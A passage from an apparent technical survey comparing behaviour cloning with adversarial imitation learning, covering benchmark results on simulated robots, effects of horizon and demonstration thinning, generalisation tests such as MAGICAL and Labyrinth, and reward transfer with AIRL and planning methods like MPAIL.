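Most of the evidence that AIL beats BC on long tasks comes from simulated robots, and the usual test setup dates back to the first GAIL experiments. Ho and Ermon trained experts on nine control tasks using the true rewards, then compared GAIL with BC and two older matching methods. Three tasks were small, classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used the MuJoCo physics simulator and involved a reaching arm and five robots that hop, walk or run.

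All the methods trained the same kind of network, with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each demonstration supplied about 50 state-action pairs, or about one in twenty of the 1,000 in a full Hopper episode. BC set aside 30% of its pairs to decide when to stop training, so with four Hopper demonstrations it had about 140 pairs to learn from.

The table gives the average returns with the fewest and the most demonstrations tried on each robot.

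| Robot | Demonstrations | Expert | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Walker | 25 | 6,717 | 1,600 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
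| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (arm) | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher (arm) | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

GAIL scores far higher than BC on the five moving robots when demonstrations are few, but the individual BC scores are less reliable than they look. On Walker, BC scored 32 with 4 demonstrations, 5,947 with 11, 1,264 with 18 and 1,600 with 25. Each score is an average over 50 episodes of a single trained policy, so one lucky or unlucky training run could produce the jump at 11 demonstrations.

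On Reacher, BC scored higher than GAIL with 4 and 18 demonstrations and about the same with 11. With 4 demonstrations, a small bonus for keeping the policy random raised GAIL's score from −67 to −32, still well below BC's. Reacher episodes last only 50 steps, so its demonstrations were probably complete, unlike those for the other robots.

This fits an argument by Li and colleagues, who attribute BC's poor results to the thinning. When a robot's motion is nearly deterministic, a learner that starts where the expert started and copies each action will stay on the demonstrated path to the end. For tabular tasks with deterministic transitions, they bound the gap between BC's return and the expert's at order |S|H/N, instead of the general |S|H²/N. As a share of the expert's return, a gap of this order does not grow with the horizon.

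Thinning removes nineteen of every twenty states from the path, so the removed states are in effect undemonstrated. On Hopper, BC then has to infer the expert's actions during gaps of 0.16 seconds. Thinning harms AIL much less because AIL uses the recordings to estimate how often the expert visits each kind of state, and neighbouring pairs add little to that estimate.

### One Hopper demonstration at four horizons

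Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the horizon by giving BC and AIL a single Hopper demonstration and varying the episode length from 100 to 2,000 steps. Their AIL method was a neural-network version of TV-AIL, built on Kostrikov and colleagues' improved GAIL. Each value below is an average over five runs, and the last column is BC's gap divided by the expert's return.

| Horizon | Expert's return | Gap, BC | Gap, AIL | BC's gap as a share |
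|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 222 | 2.56 | 15.86 | 1% |
| 500 | 1,534 | 571 | −6 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3,202 | 2,543 | 33 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 6,497 | 6,241 | −32 | 96% |

A negative gap means the learner slightly outscored the expert. BC was ahead at 100 steps (less than a second of hopping), but the difference is within the spread between runs. At 2,000 steps BC earned almost none of the expert's score, while AIL stayed within about 1% of the expert's score from 500 steps onwards.

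BC improved only slowly with more demonstrations. At 1,000 steps, its gap was 2,543 with one demonstration, 2,885 with four, 2,225 with seven and 1,397 with ten. AIL's gap was never more than 33.

Episodes end when the robot falls, which may account for part of AIL's score, but probably not most of it. A learner with an untrained discriminator reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, as described earlier, compared with about 3,170 for AIL here.

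Compounding error alone cannot explain the BC figures. Subtracting the gaps from the expert's returns shows that BC earned about 219, 962, 659 and 256 points at the four horizons. A policy with a fixed chance of falling at each step would earn at least as much in a longer episode as in a shorter one. Yet the policies trained for 2,000 steps earned barely more than the expert earns in 100. The 2,000-step setting must have produced worse policies, even though a longer demonstration normally contains more data.

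The result also conflicts with *Rethinking ValueDice*, which the same four researchers published in the same year. In that paper, BC with weight decay nearly matched the expert on simulated robots after training on one complete demonstration. Thinning or different regularisation could explain the conflict, but Xu and colleagues do not mention thinning in their description of the Hopper experiments.

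### Longer episodes without a larger gap

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reports nearly the opposite result. Foster, Block and Misra trained BC on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on BeamRider, an Atari shooting game played from images. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's return stayed the same. BC's gap on Walker2d changed little with the horizon. On BeamRider it shrank as episodes got longer, perhaps because longer episodes supply more training data.

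The gap did grow in two other tasks. The increase was slight in a toy driving task, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles and earns no reward if it collides. It was clear in a task where a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complicated as the task gets longer. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied together the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices and took the logarithm. This measure grew much more for the brackets than for the car, which is consistent with their explanation, but two tasks are little evidence.

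These experiments show that BC can maintain its performance as episodes get longer. None of them included AIL, so they don't show how BC would compare with a learner that trains by acting in the environment.

### What could explain the disagreement

The Hopper and Walker2d experiments differ in several ways at once, and nobody has changed them one at a time.

| Difference | Could it explain the disagreement? | Evidence so far |
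|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Not by itself | BC's gap on Hopper also grows as a share of the expert's return |
| Training loss | Unlikely | Log loss and squared error did about equally well on Walker2d and the car task |
| Early termination | Not for these two robots | Both robots' episodes end after a fall |
| Number of demonstrations | Probably | One to ten on Hopper, at a single horizon |
| Overfitting | Possibly | Weight decay helped with one demonstration |
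| Thinning | Possibly | Results on other robots, but none across horizons |
| Learner's network | Possibly | No direct test |

The number of demonstrations is the most plausible explanation. BC's log-loss guarantee is proportional to log |Π|/N. With one demonstration and a neural network, this bound exceeds the largest possible return, so it is consistent with complete failure at any horizon. Foster and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, using up to 500 on Walker2d. On Hopper, BC's gap fell from 79% of the expert's return with one demonstration to 44% with ten. Settling the question would require repeating the Hopper experiment at all four horizons with many more demonstrations.

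Overfitting is a closely related problem. On Walker2d, the loss on held-out expert episodes determined when training stopped. With only one expert episode, none can be held out for this. Li and colleagues found that BC trained on a single demonstration performed well early in training and then got worse.

The Walker2d learner also had the advantage of using exactly the same network design as the expert, which ensured that it could represent the expert and so satisfied the realisability assumption. This is not guaranteed when the expert is a person or a controller of unknown design.

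Termination may still matter for BeamRider. A poor move there probably leads to a missed target more often than it ends the game, so BC has time to recover, whereas a similar mistake in Hopper would end the episode.

### A plateau in a two-player game

*KlaskTron-IL*, published in November 2026 by Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, makes the comparison in a two-player game. Each player slides a magnetic peg around a small board and tries to knock a ball into the other's goal. The policy takes twelve numbers as input, the positions and velocities of both pegs and the ball, and outputs a velocity command 50 times a second. Episodes last at most 250 steps, which is short compared with Hopper, but the opponent constantly creates new situations.

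Behaviour cloning first trained on 27 minutes of human play, about 80,000 steps. It learned to follow the ball, but its peg drifted to the edges of the board, where the human players' pegs seldom went. Sohm and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recover after a collision pushes the peg somewhere unfamiliar.

They then trained BC on recordings of a program that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Going from 80,000 to 5 million recorded steps improved BC's predictions of the expert's actions but not its goal difference. Five training runs at each size gave overlapping confidence intervals. The largest dataset did produce more contact with the ball and quicker reactions.

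This pattern is consistent with compounding error, but another explanation is at least as plausible. The recorded human actions were derived from changes in the peg's position, so the velocity inputs nearly revealed the actions BC had to predict. To prevent this, the researchers set all velocity inputs to zero throughout the BC experiments. If that includes the runs on synthetic data, BC was being trained to copy an expert that had access to the ball's velocity when BC did not, and no number of demonstrations would fix that. The researchers note that they have not reproduced the plateau with other network designs or settings.

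GAIL had a different problem. Its discriminator learned that experts stay close to the ball, but the policy played badly. In 99.65% of steps, the policy's commands were at their limit of 1.0 metres per second, five times the expert's limit, so the discriminator might have told the policy from the expert by the size of their commands alone. Sohm and colleagues say their peg-and-ball test shows which features of a state affect the score. They do not claim that it explains GAIL's poor play or shows a basic limit of the method.

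In direct matches, GAIL had a "goals ratio" of 1.36 against BC. The paper does not define the ratio, but if it is goals scored divided by goals conceded, two copies of the same policy playing each other should get about 1. Copies of BC got 1.05 and copies of GAIL got 1.14, so some of the 1.36 may come from noise or from an advantage to one side of the board. When each policy played itself, GAIL's peg ended up in a goal in about 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for BC. These figures come from one trained policy per method, and the paper does not state which demonstrations GAIL used.

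BC has one practical advantage here, because nearly all its commands stay within the range the simulator's motor model covers. The researchers ran the BC policy trained on 5 million steps on the physical board without further training. It touched the ball 31% less often than the expert program. Its 90th-percentile time to get back to the ball after losing contact was 5.6 seconds, compared with the expert's 3.4. This is unusually direct evidence about recovery, but it comes from only 7.3 minutes of play, split between the two policies. The researchers did not try GAIL on the hardware.

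### Newer methods on familiar robots

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* tests BC and three forms of AIL. Li, Zhou and Zhang gave every method 64 demonstrations and averaged the results of three training runs.

| Robot | Expert | BC | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
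| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

All three AIL methods beat BC on all three robots. On Humanoid, the gaps between AIL methods are much larger than the gap between GAIL and BC. GAIL reached 27% of the expert's return, while MB-AIL, which learns a model of the environment, reached 99%. In 2016, GAIL had outscored its expert on an earlier version of Humanoid, with 80 thinned demonstrations and 75 million steps of practice. Its lower score here could be due to less practice, different experts or different tuning.

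Putting the Hopper results from three papers side by side shows how much the baseline varies.

| Source | Demonstrations | BC, share of expert's return | AIL, share of expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon | 4, thinned | 1% | 101% |
| Ho and Ermon | 25, thinned | 95% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 | 21% | 99% |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 | 56% | 100% |
| Li, Zhou and Zhang | 64 | 79% | 89% to 96% |

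AIL consistently performs close to the expert. BC improves with more data within each paper's rows, but this pattern does not hold across papers, since BC did better with 25 thinned demonstrations in 2016 than with 64 demonstrations in the newest experiment. Experts, network designs and training settings evidently matter a great deal, so one paper's BC result is weak evidence of what BC could achieve with the same data.

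### Manipulation and language models

Research on robot manipulation has mostly developed without adversarial training. The October 2026 survey *Physical AI* divides imitation into BC, methods that preserve several valid ways of doing a task, and expert supervision at states the learner reaches. It describes robomimic, a study that tested six methods on five simulated and three real tasks. All six methods learn from recorded data alone. Human demonstrations were enough to solve tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison could not solve.

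For BC on such tasks, who gives the demonstrations can matter as much as how many there are. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) repeats some of the robomimic experiments. On the Square task, where a robot arm fits a nut over a peg, BC succeeded 61% of the time with 90 demonstrations from better operators and 42% with 90 from worse operators. With proficient operators, increasing the number of demonstrations from 36 to 180 raised success from 33% to 88%, although the 88% figure comes from a single training run.

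*RoboManipBaselines* (2025) tested three kinds of policy on five simulated manipulation tasks. For many combinations of policy and task, success did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations, and sometimes it fell. The suggested reason is that larger datasets contain more varied movements, which can be harder to copy. This pattern resembles the unexplained reversals in OCBench.

These manipulation results suggest that BC's errors in practice have causes that would not appear in experiments with a single, consistent robot expert. They do not show whether BC or AIL performs better, because they do not compare the two.

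Language models provide a more direct comparison. When a company shares only its model's text output, other developers can still use that model as a "teacher" and train a smaller "student" model on its text. The standard method is supervised learning on the teacher's answers. This is BC, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) introduced an adversarial alternative called GAD. The student writes its own answers, a discriminator learns to tell them from the teacher's, and the discriminator's score is used as the student's reward.

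GAD consistently beat the supervised method. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a student with 14 billion parameters, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of user conversations. GPT-4o graded the responses. A discriminator can easily reward the teacher's style, and an automatic grader may also score that style highly, so some of the improvement could be in style rather than substance.

The comparison is still useful because one of the usual objections to AIL doesn't apply to it. In text generation, the next state is the old text with a new word added, so the dynamics are already known. Practice takes computation but gives the student no information about the environment that the supervised learner lacks. GAD's advantage must come from something else, such as training on the student's own answers or using a different objective. However, GAD's discriminator scores whole answers, while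 GAIL's scores each step, so the result does not transfer directly to robots.

Later papers concentrate on the difficulties of making GAD work:

- *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies the conversion of the discriminator's scores into a useful training signal as the main problem.
- *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stabilises the learned reward with comparisons that persist through training, while the student still learns from fresh answers. This is similar in spirit to the replay buffers used with robots.
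- *SODA* (2026) drops adversarial training because of its cost. It collects the student's answers once, before training, and contrasts them with the teacher's.

If a fixed set of the student's answers worked as well as a constantly updated discriminator, that would suggest that much of GAD's benefit comes from seeing the student's typical mistakes.

### What these benchmarks can measure

GAIL's 2016 lead over BC on HalfCheetah is better evidence for AIL than its similar lead on Hopper. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, whereas the early-termination effect described earlier may have helped GAIL on Hopper. Thinning the demonstrations still put BC at a disadvantage on both robots.

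One complete demonstration can be enough for BC on these nearly deterministic robot tasks, so Li and colleagues recommend benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting states. Even complete demonstrations would leave out more states in such tasks.

A better benchmark would also report more than the return. A policy can get a high return on Hopper either by recovering well from leaning or by almost never leaning. To distinguish these two kinds of policy, an experimenter could push both robots into the same off-course state and count how often each one resumes normal hopping. None of the Hopper experiments above included this test.

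Nearly all the robot experts in these comparisons were trained neural networks, and many always took the same action in the same state. Human demonstrators vary their movements, remember earlier plans and differ in skill. BC may struggle more with human data, but AIL may too, because a discriminator can learn to recognise human quirks unrelated to the task. Locomotion results from synthetic experts can't show which effect is larger.

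Comparisons should also report the amount of practice alongside the scores. GAIL used 25 million steps on Hopper in 2016, or about 56 hours of simulated hopping. BC reached 95% of the expert's return with 25 demonstrations and no practice. Four demonstrations were enough for GAIL, but the extra 21 amount to less than three minutes of expert hopping. If the expert was available, recording more demonstrations would have required much less hopping than practice did. On Humanoid, BC reached only 59% of the expert's return even with 240 demonstrations, so the case for practice is stronger there.

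Tuning can give either method extra information. The robomimic procedure runs a BC policy for 50 test episodes at regular intervals during training and reports its best success rate. Selecting the best rate uses information about task success that a BC learner is not supposed to have. Ho and Ermon similarly used the true return to judge the randomness bonus on Reacher.

Without the true reward, it is hard to choose good settings for either method. For BC, the obvious substitute for the reward is the error on held-out demonstrations. In a Walker2d training run by Foster and colleagues, this error tracked the return closely under log loss but less well under squared error, and in the Klask game the error fell while the results stayed flat. AIL lacks an obvious substitute because a discriminator accuracy near 50% can mean either a good imitation or a poor discriminator. A fair comparison would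 give both methods the same number of test episodes for choosing settings and count those episodes in each method's total interaction with the environment.

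## New starting points and changed environments

Nearly all the comparisons so far tested learners under the conditions they had trained in. AIL's objective gives no guarantee under other conditions, even if the learner matched the expert perfectly in training.

### Why a match does not carry over

A state-action distribution depends on the policy, the starting points and the transition rule, so changing the environment changes both the learner's distribution and the expert's. Nobody has recorded the expert's new distribution, and the learner has not practised in the new environment.

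Suppose an expert always reaches a charging point through the left of two corridors, and a learner matches this behaviour exactly. At test time, a barrier blocks the left corridor. A human expert would turn right, but the learner still turns left. Adversarial training may even have strengthened this tendency, because the discriminator would have classified every visit to the right corridor as non-expert.

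New starting points with the same transition rule are a milder case. Let g(s) be the learner's expected loss, compared with the expert, in episodes that begin at s. If the expert is optimal, g(s) is never negative, and the imitation gap is its average over the starting points. Let ρ be how often each start occurs in training and ρ′ how often it occurs in the test. If no start is more than C times as common in the test as in training, then

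$$\sum_s \rho'(s)\,g(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s \rho(s)\,g(s)$$

Making a rare start ten times as common can therefore multiply the gap by at most ten. For a state that was never a starting state in training, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The result then depends on whether the learner passed through that state during training and on how its networks interpolate.

A learner can also carry over its learned reward. It can use the reward to train a new policy in the new environment, which takes more practice, or to plan there, which takes a model of the transition rule. Neither approach is directly comparable to a fixed BC policy.

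### Benchmarks that change the setting

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduces an early test of this kind. A robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace, and all the demonstrations for a task begin from one fixed layout. Most test versions change one thing, such as the layout, the colours, the number of blocks or the friction. Episodes have a fixed length, which removes the early-termination signal that complicates results on Hopper.

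Existing methods overfitted to the demonstrated layout. Toyer and colleagues tried common remedies, such as shifting and recolouring the training images or training on several tasks at once. The remedies sometimes helped with small changes, but not with changes that required substantially different behaviour.

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* with Labyrinth, a set of small mazes. The learner sees a picture of the whole maze and moves one tile at a time. The 5 × 5 mazes are divided into training, validation and test groups, each with 100 different wall layouts. In these groups, the start is at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. The demonstrations are shortest paths through the training mazes. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved, with results for the training mazes with a different start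 in the last column.

| Method | Training | Validation | Test | New start only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 | 68 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 | 62 |
| SQIL | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| BC, ten times the training | 100 | 41 | 34 | Not reported |
| BC, stronger image encoder | 100 | 56 | 53 | Not reported |

In the test mazes, GAIL leads BC by a single maze. Only BC received the extra training and the stronger encoder, so the last two rows don't show that BC generalises better than GAIL. The first BC policy had not learned its training mazes, so its test score partly reflects unfinished training. GAIL might have improved just as much with the same changes.

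It is also unclear whether GAIL interacted with the environment during training. Gavenski and Rodrigues call it offline, meaning that it did not, but standard GAIL does. They also state that they confined all interaction to the training mazes, so even if GAIL did interact, it never did so in a test maze. If it did not interact at all, its scores are not evidence about AIL as defined here.

Moving only the start didn't hurt any method's performance. GAIL solved 68% of these mazes and BC 40%, but GAIL already led by a similar margin from the original starts, so its lead here isn't evidence that it generalises better.

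Every method scored zero when the goal was moved as well. The goal tile has its own colour, but in the training mazes it is always in the same corner. The demonstrations therefore fit "go to the coloured tile" and "go to the upper right" equally well, and no method could learn to distinguish the two from more practice in those mazes.

Maze size also affects the results. On 4 × 4 mazes, BC solved 34% of the training mazes and 37% of the test mazes, while GAIL solved 33% and 36%. Gavenski and Rodrigues note that small mazes are more likely to share a route, so a learner can solve some new ones with a path it learned in training.

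They also checked how much new starting points matter on the usual benchmarks. On Hopper, they looked up the recorded state closest to the robot's current one and replayed the expert's action from it. This earned 3,530 points, compared with the expert's 3,536. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, they replayed one recorded sequence of actions without looking at the state. This averaged −104.9 over 100 new episodes, and anything above −110 counts as solving the task.

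A high return on Hopper is therefore poor evidence that a learner can handle new starting points. The lookup method, a form of BC with no neural network, came closer to the expert than most of the trained BC policies described earlier. The datasets differ, but the result fits Park and Levine's suggestion that following one recorded path can be safer than averaging over many.

### Misleading clues

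A learner can also fail in a new setting because it relied on the wrong part of its input. Suppose a driver's recordings include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. BC can predict braking almost perfectly from the light and ignore the road. When the cloned policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy has already braked, so it may never brake.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found this kind of failure in several control tasks and in realistic driving. It explains how extra information can make BC worse, since hiding the light would force the policy to use the road. The environment need not change for this to happen. The clue works in the expert's recordings and fails as soon as the learner acts.

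Their remedy needs either practice or expert queries. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the learner first trains policies for many guesses about which inputs matter, then uses targeted trials to find the right guess. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that the tests used simplified environments with a misleading input added by hand. Its own method targets one common clue, the previous action, and needs no practice. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) also improves BC without practice, by discouraging the policy from exploiting such clues, but it does not identify which inputs are the causes.

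Practice should stop AIL from relying on the dashboard light, because a learner that never brakes soon ends up in states the expert avoids. But it cannot correct reliance on a clue that holds throughout training and fails only in the test. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), GAIL and the other baselines failed when the input contained misleading variables, while a method that also planned during the test was much more robust.

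Irrelevant features can mislead BC if they predict the expert's action, but they can mislead a discriminator if they distinguish the expert's data from the learner's. If the expert's videos show a blue wall and the learner's show a white one, the discriminator can separate the two sets by wall colour alone. The learner's scores then stay near 0 however it behaves, because its actions can't change the colour of the wall.

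In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) identified the discriminator's use of irrelevant features as a critical weakness of adversarial imitation learning from images. They constrained the discriminator's training to discourage this, and their method outperformed both GAIL and behaviour cloning on robot manipulation tasks with human demonstrations.

In *SeMAIL* (2023), the expert and the learner controlled the same simulated cheetah in front of different background videos. With an earlier method, the discriminator scored the learner near zero, so the learner had almost no signal to follow. When the learner's model separated the cheetah's body from the background, the scores rose to about 0.5 and the learner improved.

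### Carrying over the reward

In the corridor example, the learner needs to pursue the expert's goal without copying the expert's route. Fu, Luo and Levine designed AIRL to do this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). After training, they keep only the learned reward and use it to train a new policy in the changed environment.

The approach fails if the learned reward depends on details of the old environment. Suppose the charging point is one step away by the left corridor and three steps by the right, arriving earns one point, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going left is then worth 1 and going right 0.81. An unrestricted AIRL discriminator learns the advantage of each action, which is its value minus that of the best action. Ignoring AIRL's bonus for randomness, the advantage is 0 for left and −0.19 for right.

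These rewards work well in the original building. But if a barrier closes the left corridor, a robot that keeps turning left stays in place and receives 0 at every step. Going right gives −0.19 at the fork and 0 afterwards, so a learner trained on this reward will keep driving into the barrier. If the reward depended only on the state, the robot would receive it at the charging point whichever way it arrived.

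AIRL therefore builds its discriminator from two functions:

$$D=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state. The function g is the reward that AIRL keeps. The function h absorbs whatever depends on the old environment, and ideally it becomes the old value function. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, under these conditions:

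- The true reward depends only on the state. Hopper's does not quite qualify, because of its penalty for large torques.
- The expert is optimal, apart from a specified amount of randomness, and training reaches the exact optimum.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- The environment is "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all the states.

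The last condition can fail in a simple maze where the tiles are coloured like a chessboard and every move leads to a neighbouring tile. Each move then changes the colour of the robot's tile, so no link connects the two colours. Because the colours alternate along every path, adding a bonus of k on white tiles and subtracting k on black ones hardly changes the ranking of policies when γ is close to 1. An observer therefore cannot tell from the expert's behaviour whether the bonus is there. But in a new maze where the robot can stand still, the best plan under this reward may be to stay on a white tile and collect k at every step.

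Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in a maze with a moved wall and on a four-legged robot whose front legs they shrank and disabled. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the changed maze. On the damaged robot it scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for a GAIL policy transferred without retraining. These scores alone don't show that AIRL learned a better reward, because the AIRL policy was retrained on the damaged robot and the GAIL policy was not. Retraining with other learned rewards also failed to make the robot move forward, which is stronger evidence that AIRL's reward was better.

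Restricting the reward to depend only on states can lower performance in an unchanged environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) recount in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several later studies found AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and that some critics considered decomposability too idealised. They defend AIRL with a different condition, which requires P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition. They blame poor transfer on the reinforcement learning algorithm instead, and report much better results from using one algorithm to learn the reward and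 another to train on it.

The defence is not fully convincing. A maze with one white tile, one black tile and a forced move between them has a P − I of rank one, as required, yet the hidden bonus remains possible, so the condition does not seem sufficient on its own. A typical random matrix also lets every state lead to every other in one step, but no walking robot can move between states that freely.

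Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) try to relax the state-only restriction in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They let the reward depend on actions, but first compress each state-action pair into a form with as little information as possible about the transition rule.

### Planning with the learned reward

Planning can avoid the extra practice that AIRL needs in a new setting. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, replace the policy network with a planner, both during training and afterwards. Their method, MPAIL, works as follows at every step:

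1. Sample 512 sequences of ten actions.
2. Use a model of the transition rule to predict the states each sequence would lead to.
3. Score the predicted states with the learned reward, and use a learned value function to estimate what would follow the tenth step.
4. Average the sequences, giving more weight to those with better scores, and sample new ones around the average.
5. After five rounds, carry out the first action and start again.

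Han and colleagues trained the planner on four demonstrations of a simulated car that starts near one point and drives to a goal about 14 metres away. They then placed cars anywhere in a 40 × 40 metre square, facing in random directions, and ran each for ten seconds. The planner drove towards the goal from far more places than the GAIL policy did. Under GAIL or BC, many cars that started close to the demonstrated route but faced away from the goal never left that area. The paper reports final positions and rewards, not a success rate, so the difference is hard to quantify.

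Part of this advantage came from outside the demonstrations. MPAIL had a supplied model of how a car steers, which was approximate and ignored slipping, while GAIL had no model. A second version of MPAIL learned its model during practice, so it had the same information as GAIL. It still did clearly better than GAIL and BC, although it took longer routes from distant starts, where its model was probably unreliable.

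Something learned in training must therefore have remained useful far from the demonstrations, and Han and colleagues' other tests suggest that it was mainly the value function. A ten-step plan covers three metres at most, so a plan from a distant start cannot reach the goal or the demonstrated route. The value function indicates which way to go to reach expert-like driving. Without it, cars that began facing the wrong way often drove about at random and never returned. The discriminator identifies expert-like driving, and without its reward the planner improved quickly but was unstable.

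A planner also needs less from its networks than a policy does. A policy network has to output the right steering command in every state, whereas a planner works out the steering itself and only needs a value function that ranks nearby places correctly. If that ranking is wrong in a distant area, the planner will fail there too.

The test changed the starting points but not the car or the ground. The car probably strayed far from the demonstrated route during early practice, so it may have already visited some of the new starting points. The experiment is good evidence that planning makes better use of practice, but weaker evidence about how the learner behaves in states it has never visited.

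A second experiment did change the environment. Han and colleagues recorded one human-driven trajectory of a small real car, trained each method in simulation, and ran the learned policies on the real car without further training. The table covers each method's best five laps. The human driver averaged 1.0 metres per second.

| Method | Average distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
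| GAIL policy | 0.56 m | 0.37 m/s |
| Planner using GAIL's reward | 0.37 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | 0.17 m | 0.70 m/s |

The first two methods use the same reward in different ways, so GAIL's reward was more useful on the real car than GAIL's policy. This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues, who consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward because it outputs 0.5 everywhere once training succeeds. Here GAIL had not converged reliably even in simulation, so its discriminator presumably still contained information. The unreliable convergence also means that the GAIL policy's poor driving was not purely a failure to transfer from simulation. The planner using GAIL's reward also needed tuning by hand.

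MPAIL does not yet scale well to complicated bodies. A ten-step plan for a four-legged robot with eight motors has 80 numbers, and random sampling finds few good plans. MPAIL trained such a robot to walk, but more slowly than GAIL did.

### Methods from 2026

*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* explicitly aims to handle unseen situations. Its discriminator compares the changes between successive states instead of the states themselves, because a familiar change can occur between unfamiliar states. The method limits adversarial training to ten passes at a low learning rate to avoid copying the demonstrations too closely.

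The method outperformed its competitors in five widely used environments, and its scores varied less. The paper takes this smaller spread as a sign of better generalisation to unseen scenarios, but the spread mainly shows consistency in the environments where the method was trained. Gavenski and Rodrigues, two of the paper's three authors, had already shown that starting points vary little on standard benchmarks.

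*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) extends planning to real robot arms with a successor called MPAIL2. MPAIL2 learns from camera images, without the expert's actions, and trains its model, reward, value function and policy together from scratch. The policy only supplies candidate plans to the planner.

A robot arm was trained to push a block or to pick up and place an object, and then to do the same task in the opposite direction. For the second stage, one set of runs started from the networks trained in the first stage and another started from scratch. The table shows success rates over three runs of 50 trials each.

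| Method | Push, from scratch | Push, transferred | Place, from scratch | Place, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best version saved | 88% | 90% | 53% | 94% |
| MPAIL2, final version | 80% | 64% | 43% | 47% |
| Without the planner, best version saved | 53% | 14% | 12% | 16% |
| BC | 26% | 16% | 12% | 18% |

The transferred arm trained further on the new task, so this is evidence of faster learning, not of immediate success in an unseen setting. For pushing, it reached its best result after 20 minutes instead of 50. The researchers picked the best versions afterwards by testing for success, which makes transfer look more reliable than it was. In the final versions, transfer helped little with placing and did worse than starting from scratch for pushing.

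Without the planner, reusing the old networks reduced success at pushing from 53% to 14%. The old policy presumably kept moving the arm in the old direction, whereas a planner can discard the policy's proposed actions when others score higher under the new reward. The planner helped most early in training. Once the reward had settled, the policy performed better on its own.

MPAIL2 also provides some direct evidence of recovery. For the first few minutes of practice, an arm that missed its grasp carried on with the rest of the demonstrated movement empty-handed, much as BC did. After about ten minutes, it had learned to retry the grasp before continuing. It learned this without any reward from the researchers or any example of a failed grasp. However, the missed grasps happened in the training environment, where the arm could practise recovering from them. All the tasks used a single arm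 at a table, and a person still had to reset the objects between episodes.
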